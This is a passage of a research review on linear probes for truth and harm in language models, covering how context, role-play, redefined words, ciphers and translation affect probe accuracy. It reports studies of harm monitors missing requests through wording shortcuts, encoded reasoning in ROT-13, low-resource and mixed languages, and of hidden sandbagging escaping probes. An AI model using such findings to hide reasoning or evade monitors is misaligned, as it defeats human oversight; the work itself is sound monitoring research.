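In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be dishonest and labelled true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these examples. A probe that followed literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that followed the instruction would have scored near 1, so these probes did neither consistently. The result resembles Gemma's after the opposite-day announcement but before the examples. A probe trained on all their datasets together did well on each, but because of the labels, it had to learn whether a statement fitted the instruction rather than whether it was true.

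A probe might also detect whether the model is sticking to its answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then kept the probe fixed while a user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong one. This pattern did not replicate on held-out questions in four other models, so it is a weak basis for a general explanation.

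For Lampinen and colleagues, adding opposite-day examples made it harder for the probe to succeed by detecting the answer that the context calls for. It could still detect what the speaker seems to believe. Someone playing opposite day says false things but presumably knows the truth, whereas the speaker in the chakras conversation appears sincere. For a chakras question whose true answer is "no", the possibilities are:

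| Context | True answer | Answer the context calls for | What the speaker seems to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no |
| Opposite day | no | yes | no |
| Chakras conversation | no | yes | yes |

The retraining examples were like the first two rows, where the true answer always matches the speaker's apparent belief. A probe that had learned the speaker's belief would reverse in the third row, as this one did. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and the probe may have learned some other property that fits the same rows.

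### A role or a changed representation

Lampinen and colleagues favour a related explanation, that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. This fits the stories, where the model was openly writing fiction, and the two-sided argument, where the readings changed with each speaker. A lasting change in what the model treats as true would be harder to reconcile with those changes. Role-playing also explains why a replayed conversation works about as well as one Gemma took part in.

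But taking on a role doesn't always have this effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B playing historical figures such as Darwin. It compared false claims the person would have believed, such as the existence of a light-carrying aether, with false claims the person would have rejected. The model adopted the identity in every test when a system prompt described the character. For all 15 characters, the truth probe scored the period beliefs slightly higher than the other false claims, but the scores stayed outside the range of true statements.

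Training could move the scores further. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of the period beliefs by only 0.05, while a more intensive form of character training raised them by 0.124. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly, and found that it raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

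Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message and took readings at its final token, while Lampinen and colleagues took readings at the model's own "Yes" or "No". Who makes the statement probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's turn. The results may also differ because a character description leaves most of the character's opinions unstated, whereas in the chakras conversation the model makes claims about the same subject as the questions.

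Context can also change the direction that separates true from false. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models produce a true and a false response about each statement, and subtracted the false response's activation from the true one's. They did this with and without a relevant passage and measured the angle between the two differences. The angle was close to 90° in the early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones. In later layers it levelled off or grew again, depending on the model and dataset. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it.

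A probe aligned with the original direction loses sensitivity as this angle grows, and its reading reverses if the angle passes 90°. Such a rotation could produce the results in Gemma, although Adarsh and colleagues used short passages rather than conversations. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) that truth probes respond to preceding sentences, often including irrelevant ones. When they moved a premise's representation along the probe's direction, the representation of a conclusion also changed, so at least some of these directions seem to play a part in the model's inferences.

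Someone would have to train a new probe on chakras questions asked both before and after the conversation, and test it on others, to find out whether Gemma still represents the truth about chakras afterward. Lampinen and colleagues didn't do this. Training only on the later questions would be less informative, because the model's answers to them are always the opposite of the true ones. Jayabahu gives another reason to be cautious about refitting. A probe refitted for a particular prompt and a probe carried over from another prompt were both perfect on ally cases under that prompt. On the same rival cases, the refitted probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.080, while the one carried over had 0.986.

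For now, the role explanation accounts for more of the Gemma results than a loss of knowledge does. That explanation is also compatible with the probe never having measured truth, since the probe may have learned to detect the position of whichever speaker the model is playing.

### Steering in the opposite direction

Researchers also steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a separate direction, fitted at the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer should be "Yes". With no preceding conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" to both the consciousness questions and the chakras questions.

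After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to the chakras questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed answers towards "Yes". An intervention that works in one long conversation can therefore have the opposite effect in another. These results don't show that the factuality reversals caused Gemma's wrong answers, because the steering used a different direction at a different token.

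A direction can also be good for detection but poor for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues found that steering along most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers. Steering along a direction that detected truth across all their datasets slightly reduced it.

### From endorsed claims to redefined words

The meaning of "chakra" and the facts about chakras stay the same throughout the conversation, so a good factuality probe should keep its original ranking. But if a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", the true answer to "Does a doctor contain trees?" changes from no to yes, and the probe's ranking ought to change too. The sensitivity to context that counts as a failure in the chakras conversation could therefore be necessary for a probe to follow a new definition.

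A medical or harm probe may not be equally sensitive. The factuality probe reads an answer token that can draw on the question and the whole conversation, and the balanced questions stop it from relying on the words "Yes" and "No". Nothing similar stops a medical probe trained on ordinary texts from relying on the word "doctor".

The retrained probe's failure is more directly relevant. The probe learned from opposite-day examples to handle one conflict between truth and the expected answer, but it failed when a conversation created a different one. A harm probe trained on explicit glossaries might also fail when a text establishes a new meaning through repeated use. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that harmfulness directions fitted to single prompts were less robust in long conversations than directions fitted to those conversations.

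If a developer had checked the probe partway through the chakras conversation with standard test questions, it would have passed on general science while ranking the answers about chakras backwards. To catch this reversal, a check has to use the redefined words after the text has redefined them.

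## Harm probes tested with alarming vocabulary on both sides

Several researchers have tested harm probes on requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Some tests use a word in a familiar second sense, as in XSTest's question about killing a Python process, and others describe legitimate work on a sensitive topic. None of the tests gives a word a new meaning. Some probes flagged almost none of these requests, while others flagged most of them. Much of that difference seems to come from how the researchers trained and set up the probes.

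### High accuracy that does not carry over

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe to distinguish one collection of malicious prompts from one collection of ordinary ones, such as the general-purpose instructions in Alpaca. The probes used the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate for all seven models, which had 4 to 72 billion parameters.

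The probes did far worse on new collections of prompts. After training on malicious prompts from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, they caught between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench. They still correctly classified 79% to 95% of the ordinary prompts in a new collection as harmless, so most errors were missed harmful requests.

These figures depend on a fixed threshold, so they may understate how well the probes ranked the new prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 collections, then retrained them with one collection left out at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the training collections and 0.912 when they came from the omitted ones. Fomin also trained a classifier that identified which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Six of the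 collections were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a probe that recognises those collections can classify their prompts correctly without detecting harm.

Harmful and harmless datasets can differ in trivial ways. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench request ends with a full stop, while Alpaca's instructions usually don't, so a classifier could separate the two almost perfectly by punctuation. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before training. Grammar might explain some of the misses that Wang and colleagues found, though they didn't test this. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench mostly contain instructions. A probe that learned to treat questions as malicious and instructions as harmless would label nearly everything in AdvBench harmless.

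For comparison, classifiers that only counted single words, word pairs or word triples were 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the training collections, and most exceeded 95%. The probes' 98% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they detect anything beyond wording.

### The frame of a request

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether the probes relied on wording. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in malicious prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, a dangerous noun might become "bread". The probes' accuracy on these prompts fell to between 8% and 37%.

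The interpretation of this result depends on which answer counts as correct for the cleaned prompts, and the paper is inconsistent about that. One caption describes accuracy on these prompts as high, but the discussion of the follow-up experiment makes sense only if a probe is correct when it calls a cleaned prompt benign. On that reading, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless prompts.

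The replacement changed both the word and its meaning, so a probe that followed either one should have stopped flagging these prompts. Only the phrasing and structure around the replaced term stayed the same. A probe can therefore respond to something other than the word or its meaning, and a test of redefined words has to allow for that.

In the follow-up, GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts while keeping their harmless content, and the probes then flagged very few of them. The table gives the results for AdvBench and HarmBench across three models.

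| Prompt | Frame | Word and meaning | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | familiar from training | harmful | nearly all |
| Cleaned | familiar from training | harmless | 64–79% |
| Cleaned, then paraphrased | new | harmless | 0–17% |
| Original, then paraphrased | new | harmful | not tested |

The probes were not tested on paraphrased harmful requests, which would show how much they use a request's content. If they failed to flag these requests, they would be relying on little besides the frame. They missed many harmful requests in new collections, which suggests they might miss paraphrased ones too, but those collections also covered different subjects.

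Probes may also have flagged the cleaned prompts because the language model interpreted some replacements as misspellings and recovered the dangerous meaning, which would partly justify the flags. GPT-4o's instructions were to use replacements that look or sound like the originals, and one of the sample replacements isn't a normal English phrase. The paraphrasing instructions called for natural text, so some of the improvement may have come from fixing such phrases.

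In the toy model, adding a frame could mislead someone testing redefined words. Suppose a suspicious frame adds 3 to the score, while the word and the meaning each add 1 if harmful and subtract 1 if harmless. The four combinations of word and meaning then score 5, 3, 3 and 1, and a monitor with a threshold of zero flags them all. Someone who saw only that it flagged an alarming word with a harmless meaning might conclude that the probe follows the word, although word and meaning count equally. With an innocent frame that subtracts 3, the scores are −1, −3, −3 and −5, and the monitor flags nothing. The word and meaning effects are both 1 in either frame, so a tester should calculate them from the scores and try more than one frame.

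### Trigger words, layers and the model's own judgement

Individual words also affect the probes. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. The paper doesn't break this range down by model or training set, so it is less informative than its other results.

Harm probes can also give high scores to words that aren't alarming. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm and scored the individual words in a collection of web text. "Weapons" and "attack" scored high, as expected, but so did "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield". "The" has no harmful sense, so its score must have come from the surrounding text or from accidents in the training data. Such accidents are likely because each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary ones.

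Wang and colleagues found that changing the layer didn't solve the problem. They trained probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models and tested them on AdvBench, a dataset the probes hadn't been trained on.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

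Probes on later layers did better, but every probe still missed more than half of the harmful requests. On held-out prompts from the training collections, even the first-layer probes were 94% to 98% accurate. A single layer can compute little of a request's meaning, so this accuracy probably came from simple cues. Shah and colleagues found a clearer advantage in Llama-3.1-8B, where their combined probe detected more HarmBench requests at intermediate layers than near either end of the model.

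Changing the classifier didn't help much either. On Gemma-3-4B, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network all reached 99% accuracy on familiar data but only about 23% to 30% on the cleaned prompts.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether a prompt was malicious, the models did much better than the probes. Three models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four collections. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use that understanding. The comparison is incomplete because the four collections didn't include XSTest or the cleaned prompts, where vocabulary and phrasing are misleading and the models' answers would be most informative.

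### Probes trained on XSTest

A probe may do better if its training data contain alarming words in both classes. XSTest provides such data, with 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe contrasts. Tsatsos trained probes on these prompts for four base models (models without chat training). For each test, Tsatsos held out one type of safe prompt and its unsafe contrast, so the probe had to handle a kind of ambiguity it hadn't seen in training. When two safe types shared a contrast, both types were held out.

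The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used short strings of characters, reached 0.728, and one that used single words reached 0.679. For every model, the probe beat the best text-only classifier on each of the eight held-out groups.

So a harm probe can use the context around an alarming word when its training requires it to. But the probe may have learned only which neighbouring words make "kill" harmless. The language model learned that "process" is associated with computers and "person" with possible victims from far more text than the few hundred prompts used to train the text-only classifier. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the model's embeddings, which contain this general knowledge about words but nothing from context. Tsatsos left the embedding level out of the analysis.

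The probes, which were trained only on XSTest, had a smaller advantage on OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much. Tsatsos used 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process labeled safe, and 655 that it labeled toxic.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Safe but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
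| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

The percentages use the probe's default threshold of zero, where its predicted probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" are equal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead over the text-only classifier was small enough to be due to chance.

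The same probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions and separated these instructions from toxic prompts with an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998. They were therefore much better at recognising a sensitive topic than at recognising harm within one. A developer who used only ordinary instructions as harmless examples would have missed this weakness. Some of the apparent false alarms may reflect doubtful labels, and Tsatsos limits the conclusions to OR-Bench's judgements of what is safe.

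Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe built for one model still works on models later trained from it. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In these successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one differed from the base model's by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the reasoning models, however, the unchanged probes falsely flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's safe but alarming prompts, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. A developer who checked only AUROC after an update would have missed this increase.

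### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Each of Schwarz's pairs has a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic, so the topic doesn't indicate which is harmful. For example, one request might be about deploying malicious software and the other about analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them all. The 70 pairs described earlier are the main group, and three other groups bring the total to 450.

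The probes were trained on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. They separated other AdvBench requests from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999, compared with 0.70 to 0.86 on the 70 pairs. AUROC also dropped by 0.17 to 0.34 on the other three groups. At the same thresholds, the probes flagged most of the harmless requests in the main group but at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts.

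New thresholds helped only partly. When Schwarz chose them on some of the pairs and tested them on others, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate still averaged 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same activations made different errors. With thresholds set the same way, they flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

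The activations contained information beyond vocabulary. Text-only classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts did almost as well as the probes on the broad comparison, with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. On the 70 pairs, their AUROCs fell to 0.535 and 0.567, close to chance and well below those of the probes.

The classifiers that Schwarz trained on the 70 pairs largely solved the ranking problem there and also reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other groups. They had therefore learned something that applied beyond those pairs, though it may still have been phrasing. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed that the two requests shared a topic in 93% of pairs but a frame in only 72%, so in many pairs a classifier could have told the requests apart by frame alone.

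Schwarz also got good results by training on about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories instead of on the pairs. One method adjusted the difference between the class averages for the covariance of the activations, the correction that can discount irrelevant variation in the toy model. Its AUROC on the 70 pairs was 0.945 to 0.974. With thresholds set on separate requests from the same 43 categories, this method and a related one caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. The more varied training data may explain much of this, but Schwarz also changed the prompt format, the pooling and the fitting method, so we can't separate their effects.

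### Why the XSTest results disagree

The three studies give very different impressions of XSTest, although all tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B. The columns below show the main differences between their probes.

| | Malicious and ordinary collections (Wang and others) | XSTest (Tsatsos) | AdvBench and Alpaca (Schwarz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | last token | average of last eight | maximum over all tokens |
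| Layer in Llama-3.1-8B | last | 12 to 23, depending on the test | 10 |
| Threshold | the classifier's own boundary | none needed for AUROC | set to catch about 95% of AdvBench |
| XSTest result, all models | 40–80% of safe prompts flagged | AUROC of 0.878–0.931 | 0–1.2% of safe prompts flagged |

Training data probably matter most for the false-alarm rate. Schwarz's low rate doesn't show that the probes used context to recognize harmless uses of alarming words, because text-only classifiers trained on the same data, which can't use context, flagged only 2 and 12 of the 250 safe prompts (0.8% and 4.8%). AdvBench consists of direct instructions and XSTest mostly of questions, and a classifier might give every XSTest prompt a low score for that reason alone. Schwarz used only the safe prompts from XSTest. If the probes also missed the unsafe ones, their low false-alarm rate would not show that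 they can separate safe prompts from unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues could have seen the opposite effect if their malicious training prompts were questions and their ordinary ones were instructions, because a probe trained on them would tend to flag XSTest's questions regardless of meaning. Tsatsos avoided much of this problem because both training classes came from XSTest and had similar phrasing.

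The choice of token can also change a result substantially. Fomin compared the last token of the user's message with the last token of the fixed text that precedes the model's reply. At the same layer, accuracy on HarmBench was 43% at the user's token and 65% at the later one. On another collection, the user's token did better, with 71% accuracy compared with 29% at the later token.

Schwarz's probes took the highest value of each activation dimension across all tokens. If a dimension peaks at "kill", the later word "process" can't lower that peak. It can reduce the final score only by raising the peaks of dimensions with negative weights. With a redefined word, the peak might come from a mention before the definition, where the activation can't yet contain the new meaning. Taking the highest values makes it harder for later context to offset an alarming word, so it doesn't explain why Schwarz's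 probes flagged so few XSTest prompts.

The effect of the layer depends on the model and the scoring method. In three versions of a small Qwen2.5 model, Llorente-Saguer's ordinary harm directions fell below an AUROC of 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. A method based on the angle between each activation and a fitted direction stayed above 0.95 throughout. A probe can therefore do poorly at a layer because of how it uses the activation, even when the activation contains the necessary information.

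The threshold alone could account for much of the disagreement. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow normal curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.90, about what Tsatsos found. A threshold that catches 95% of unsafe prompts would then flag about 43% of safe ones, while one that catches only half of the unsafe prompts would flag about 3.5%. Depending on the threshold, the same probe could appear to match the high false-alarm rates of Wang and colleagues or come close to the low ones of Schwarz. A study that measured how much each factor contributes would have to change them one at a time and report results for both halves of XSTest.

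### When the text gives the answer away

Probes for other kinds of behaviour also rely on wording. A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability. In a test, the system prompt may tell the model to sandbag, or the model may mention it in its written reasoning, and a probe can detect those passages. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examines this for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Removing the textual evidence lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

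The same study used models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it. AUROC for sandbagging was 0.51 on these models, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89 in tests that left the revealing text in place. For bias, it was 0.58 compared with 0.74. The training may also have changed how the models represent the behaviour, so the missing words might not explain the whole difference.

If a medical probe's score for a whole text falls when a glossary redefines "doctor" as "forest", the probe may be responding to the glossary's tokens rather than the word's new meaning. A tester can check for this by leaving those tokens out of the pooled score, since later tokens can still reflect the new meaning.

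*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) found an even larger drop in AUROC for probes that detect malicious prompts, from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. Losing useful information should only have lowered AUROC to about 0.5, which is chance level. A value below 0.10 means that the remaining text led the probes to usually score malicious prompts lower than benign ones. The probes clearly depended on wording, but the size of the drop overstates how much information the removed words had provided. The paper proposes training on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, much like Schwarz's pairs.

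### From familiar ambiguity to assigned meanings

XSTest and OR-Bench can show that a probe reacts to alarming words in harmless requests. A probe that does so will probably also fail when a glossary gives an alarming word a harmless meaning, because an arbitrary new meaning is harder for a model to adopt than a familiar one. But passing these benchmarks is only weak evidence that a probe can handle glossaries, because the benchmarks use harmless meanings the model has already learned.

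Only two of XSTest's ten types of safe prompt, homonyms and figurative language, clearly change what a word means, and they make up 50 of its 250 safe prompts. Other types keep the ordinary meaning and change the situation, for example by asking about a historical event or a fictional character's privacy. A good average score could therefore hide poor results on the prompts most relevant to redefinition.

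These benchmarks also cover only half of the four-cell design. They contain alarming words in both harmful and harmless requests, but no systematic set of harmless words used with dangerous meanings. They can therefore measure how often a probe raises a false alarm because it responds to words instead of their meaning, but not how often it misses a dangerous meaning for the same reason.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, 2026) came closer to testing meanings set by the prompt. They studied probes trained to detect whether a case breaks a written rule. Their main probe had an average AUROC of 0.952 when the text included the rule and 0.955 when they deleted the rule and retrained the probe, so the probe had been detecting cases that sounded like violations.

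They then built a crossed test in which each group has two rules and two cases. One rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other to keep them for at least 90 days. A company that deletes them after 400 days breaks the first rule and follows the second, while one that deletes them after 30 days does the reverse. The answer depends on both the rule and the case, as it does with a glossary and a later sentence.

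On 800 such combinations, text-only classifiers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the design guarantees. Existing probes scored 0.50 to 0.54, and the best probe trained on the crossed data reached 0.670. A safety classifier built to take a written policy into account scored 0.535. In a separate test, this classifier usually cited the right clause, but replacing that clause with a permissive version changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

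The probes may have failed because the answer wasn't yet in the activations. Sadhu and colleagues also asked a language model to judge the cases. Its AUROC was 0.507, no better than guessing, when it had to answer with a single token, but 0.849 on a sample of the cases when it could reason step by step. Applying a glossary is usually simpler than comparing numbers under a rule, so probes might do better with redefined words. But if a model needs several steps to work out what a request means, a probe that reads only the prompt may run too early, and one that reads the model's reasoning would have a better chance.

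## Probes read on encoded or translated text

Ciphers and translations change a text's words but keep its meaning, so a probe that had learned only English vocabulary should fail on them. Several probes still work when the language model can read the encoded or translated text, which is the best evidence that probes respond to meaning.

### A model that reasons in code

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13 but answer in English. ROT-13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "doctor" becomes "qbpgbe". They then asked the model 50 questions, including one about the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model had to work out that this was Sally Ride and that she was born in California, and it wrote both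 names in ROT-13.

They built a probe for each name as follows:

1. Give the model the name in plain text, such as "Sally Ride", and save the last token's activation at every layer.
2. Subtract activations for random words, to remove what the name has in common with any other text.
3. Compare the result with the activation at each token of the encoded reasoning, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

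The similarity peaked near encoded mentions of the name and was higher there than in a random control. The gap was largest around layer 20 of 80 and shrank slowly after that. Fang and Marks also decoded the activations directly into words, which recovered the English text best around layer 58 and poorly at layer 40. The probe could therefore detect a name at layers where direct decoding worked poorly.

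This experiment covered only one model, one cipher, and the names of people and states. Fang and Marks measured average similarity, which doesn't show how many mentions a monitor would catch at a given threshold. The model also wrote the encoded text itself, so it needed some representation of "Sally Ride" to spell the name. The result may not carry over to a monitor for dangerous requests, which has to work on text that someone else wrote.

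Fang and Marks add that their training method may have helped. They trained the model on encoded versions of its own earlier reasoning and adjusted relatively few parameters, which may have left its English representations largely intact. A code that a model developed on its own might be less similar to English.

### The same probe before and after the model learns a cipher

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained harm probes on plain text and tested them, without retraining, on text in five ciphers. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct couldn't read the ciphers, the probes' AUROC was about 0.60. After the model learned the ciphers, the AUROC rose to about 0.99, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

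The probe did not change, so the improvement must have come from changes in the model's activations. A text-only classifier couldn't have improved in this way, because the text it reads was the same. This is good evidence that a probe can depend on what the model has understood.

He et al. report an AUROC of 0.9885 on ciphers, so the probe ranks 1.15% of harmful and harmless pairs in the wrong order. That is more than eleven times the error rate on plain text, which is 0.1%. They give the cipher result as "up to" 0.9885 in one place and "over" 0.9885 in another, so the result for the hardest cipher is unclear.

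An AUROC of 0.999 suggests that the harmful and harmless texts were easy to tell apart, perhaps by topic alone. Schwarz's probes did almost as well on broad data, but much worse on pairs that shared a topic. This matters less for a word like "doctor", because defining it as "forest" also changes the topic.

### Testing harm probes in other languages

Translation allows a similar test without teaching the model a new code. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained a small neural network on activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 2,800 examples translated into various languages and ciphers. To choose the layer, they calculated

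U = average similarity of a sentence to its translation − average similarity to translations of other sentences

For natural languages, U was highest at layer 57. It was much lower for ciphers, which the model had not been specially trained to read. On four toxicity collections, the classifier was 73% accurate at layer 57 and 59% to 68% accurate at three other layers. A developer might also use U for redefinitions, to find the layer where "doctor" defined as "forest" most resembles an ordinary "forest".

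Verma and colleagues trained the classifier on about half of 73 languages, 20 of them ciphers. Its average accuracy on the others was 82% across seven benchmarks. However, five of these benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. On the two that also include harmless texts, accuracy was 73% and 71%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The classifier generally did better in languages where the model was better at judging whether a review was positive or negative.

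A probe can also work in languages where the model's refusals are unreliable. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) fitted a harm direction on ten languages that are common on the web and tested it in 23 languages on three models. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten common languages but only 43.9% in six that are rare on the web, including Amharic and Swahili. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages.

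Harmful prompts scored lower in the rare languages, so a threshold set on the common languages could miss them. Resetting the threshold with one or two examples of each class from the new language often helped. The probe's ranking of prompts can therefore carry over to a new language even if the threshold has to be reset.

### When the harmless prompts look harmful

Translation changes a prompt's words but keeps other surface features. A long instruction, for example, is usually still long in Swahili. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether such features explained the good results. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. In the easy version, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, and prompt length alone separates the two classes with an AUROC of 0.688. In the hard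 version, both classes came from XSTest, and length alone gives 0.534. The table shows the probe's AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for English and five of the other languages.

| Language | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results. Its best layer was layer 3 of 32 on the easy version and layer 20 on the hard version. Layer 3 is early for a model to represent a sentence's meaning, so the near-perfect scores on the easy version probably depend heavily on surface features that survive translation. Aziz and colleagues also used Alpaca for their harmless prompts, so the same problem may affect their results.

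Even the hard version of the English test may be easier than it looks, because Balani and Panda used ordinary cross-validation, which can put similar XSTest prompts in both the training and test sets. Tsatsos's probes averaged only about 0.9 on XSTest when the test prompts were of a type missing from the training data.

Poor translation could explain some of the failures. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar scores on this check, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, the check can miss mistranslations of ambiguous words. A translator might render "kill a Python process" with a verb used only for killing living things. Translating it back would restore "kill", so the check would miss the error. The model would then have received an alarming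 word in a sense that speakers of that language may never use, which is close to a redefinition.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much weaker transfer in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with native speakers correcting the translations. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and safe prompts remained in the other language:

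retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

Each r is the average activation of the harmful prompts minus that of the safe ones. At layer 16 of three models, the share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, including six where it was negative. It was 27% for Swahili in Llama.

A probe with a small positive retained share can still separate harmful prompts from safe ones if scores vary little within each class. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 points higher than safe ones in English but only 0.5 points higher in Twi, a retained share of 5%. If scores within each class follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the AUROC in Twi is still 0.96. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.57. A negative share is worse, because harmful prompts then score lower than safe ones on average.

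Some of these negative results conflict with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Amharic on Llama and Qwen models. The two studies used different harmful prompts, and Oppong and colleagues derived their direction from English alone. Either difference could explain the conflict, so a direction that works for one set of translated prompts may not work for another.

A probe may also fail on text that mixes two languages, even when the model can process both. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that harm probes for four model families scored near chance on prompts that mixed English with another language. Retraining the probes on ten languages changed the average AUROC by only −0.006. A method that scored the prompt together with the model's response scored about 0.22 higher on average, so it detected something the probes missed. A text with a glossary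 is also an unusual mixture, and a probe might fail on it for reasons unrelated to the redefined word.

### Why a redefined word is harder

"Qbpgbe" has no ordinary meaning, so nothing competes with "doctor" when the model decodes it. A redefined "doctor" still has its old meaning, and Wang found that the old meaning interfered with the right answer in every model tested. In the toy model, an encoded word scores b²·m, the same as a neutral word, if the language model has learned the cipher perfectly and represents only the word's meaning.

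| Text | Score, a = 3, b = 1 | Score, a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" with its ordinary meaning | 10 | 10 |
| "doctor" in cipher | 1 | 9 |
| "forest" in cipher | −1 | −9 |
| "doctor" redefined as forest | 8 | −8 |

Both probes rank the encoded words correctly, so both have an AUROC of 1 on them, but the first gets the redefined word wrong. A probe that mostly tracks words can therefore get a perfect score on a cipher test, because the cipher removes the word that would have caused the error.

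The size of the scores is more informative than their ranking. In this model, the redefined word's score equals the ordinary score minus twice the encoded score. That gives 10 − (2 × 1) = 8 for the first probe and 10 − (2 × 9) = −8 for the second. The redefined word's score has the correct sign only if encoding preserves more than half of the ordinary score. Aziz and colleagues found lower scores in rare languages, possibly because familiar words no longer contributed to the score, though a weaker grasp of the language would also lower scores.

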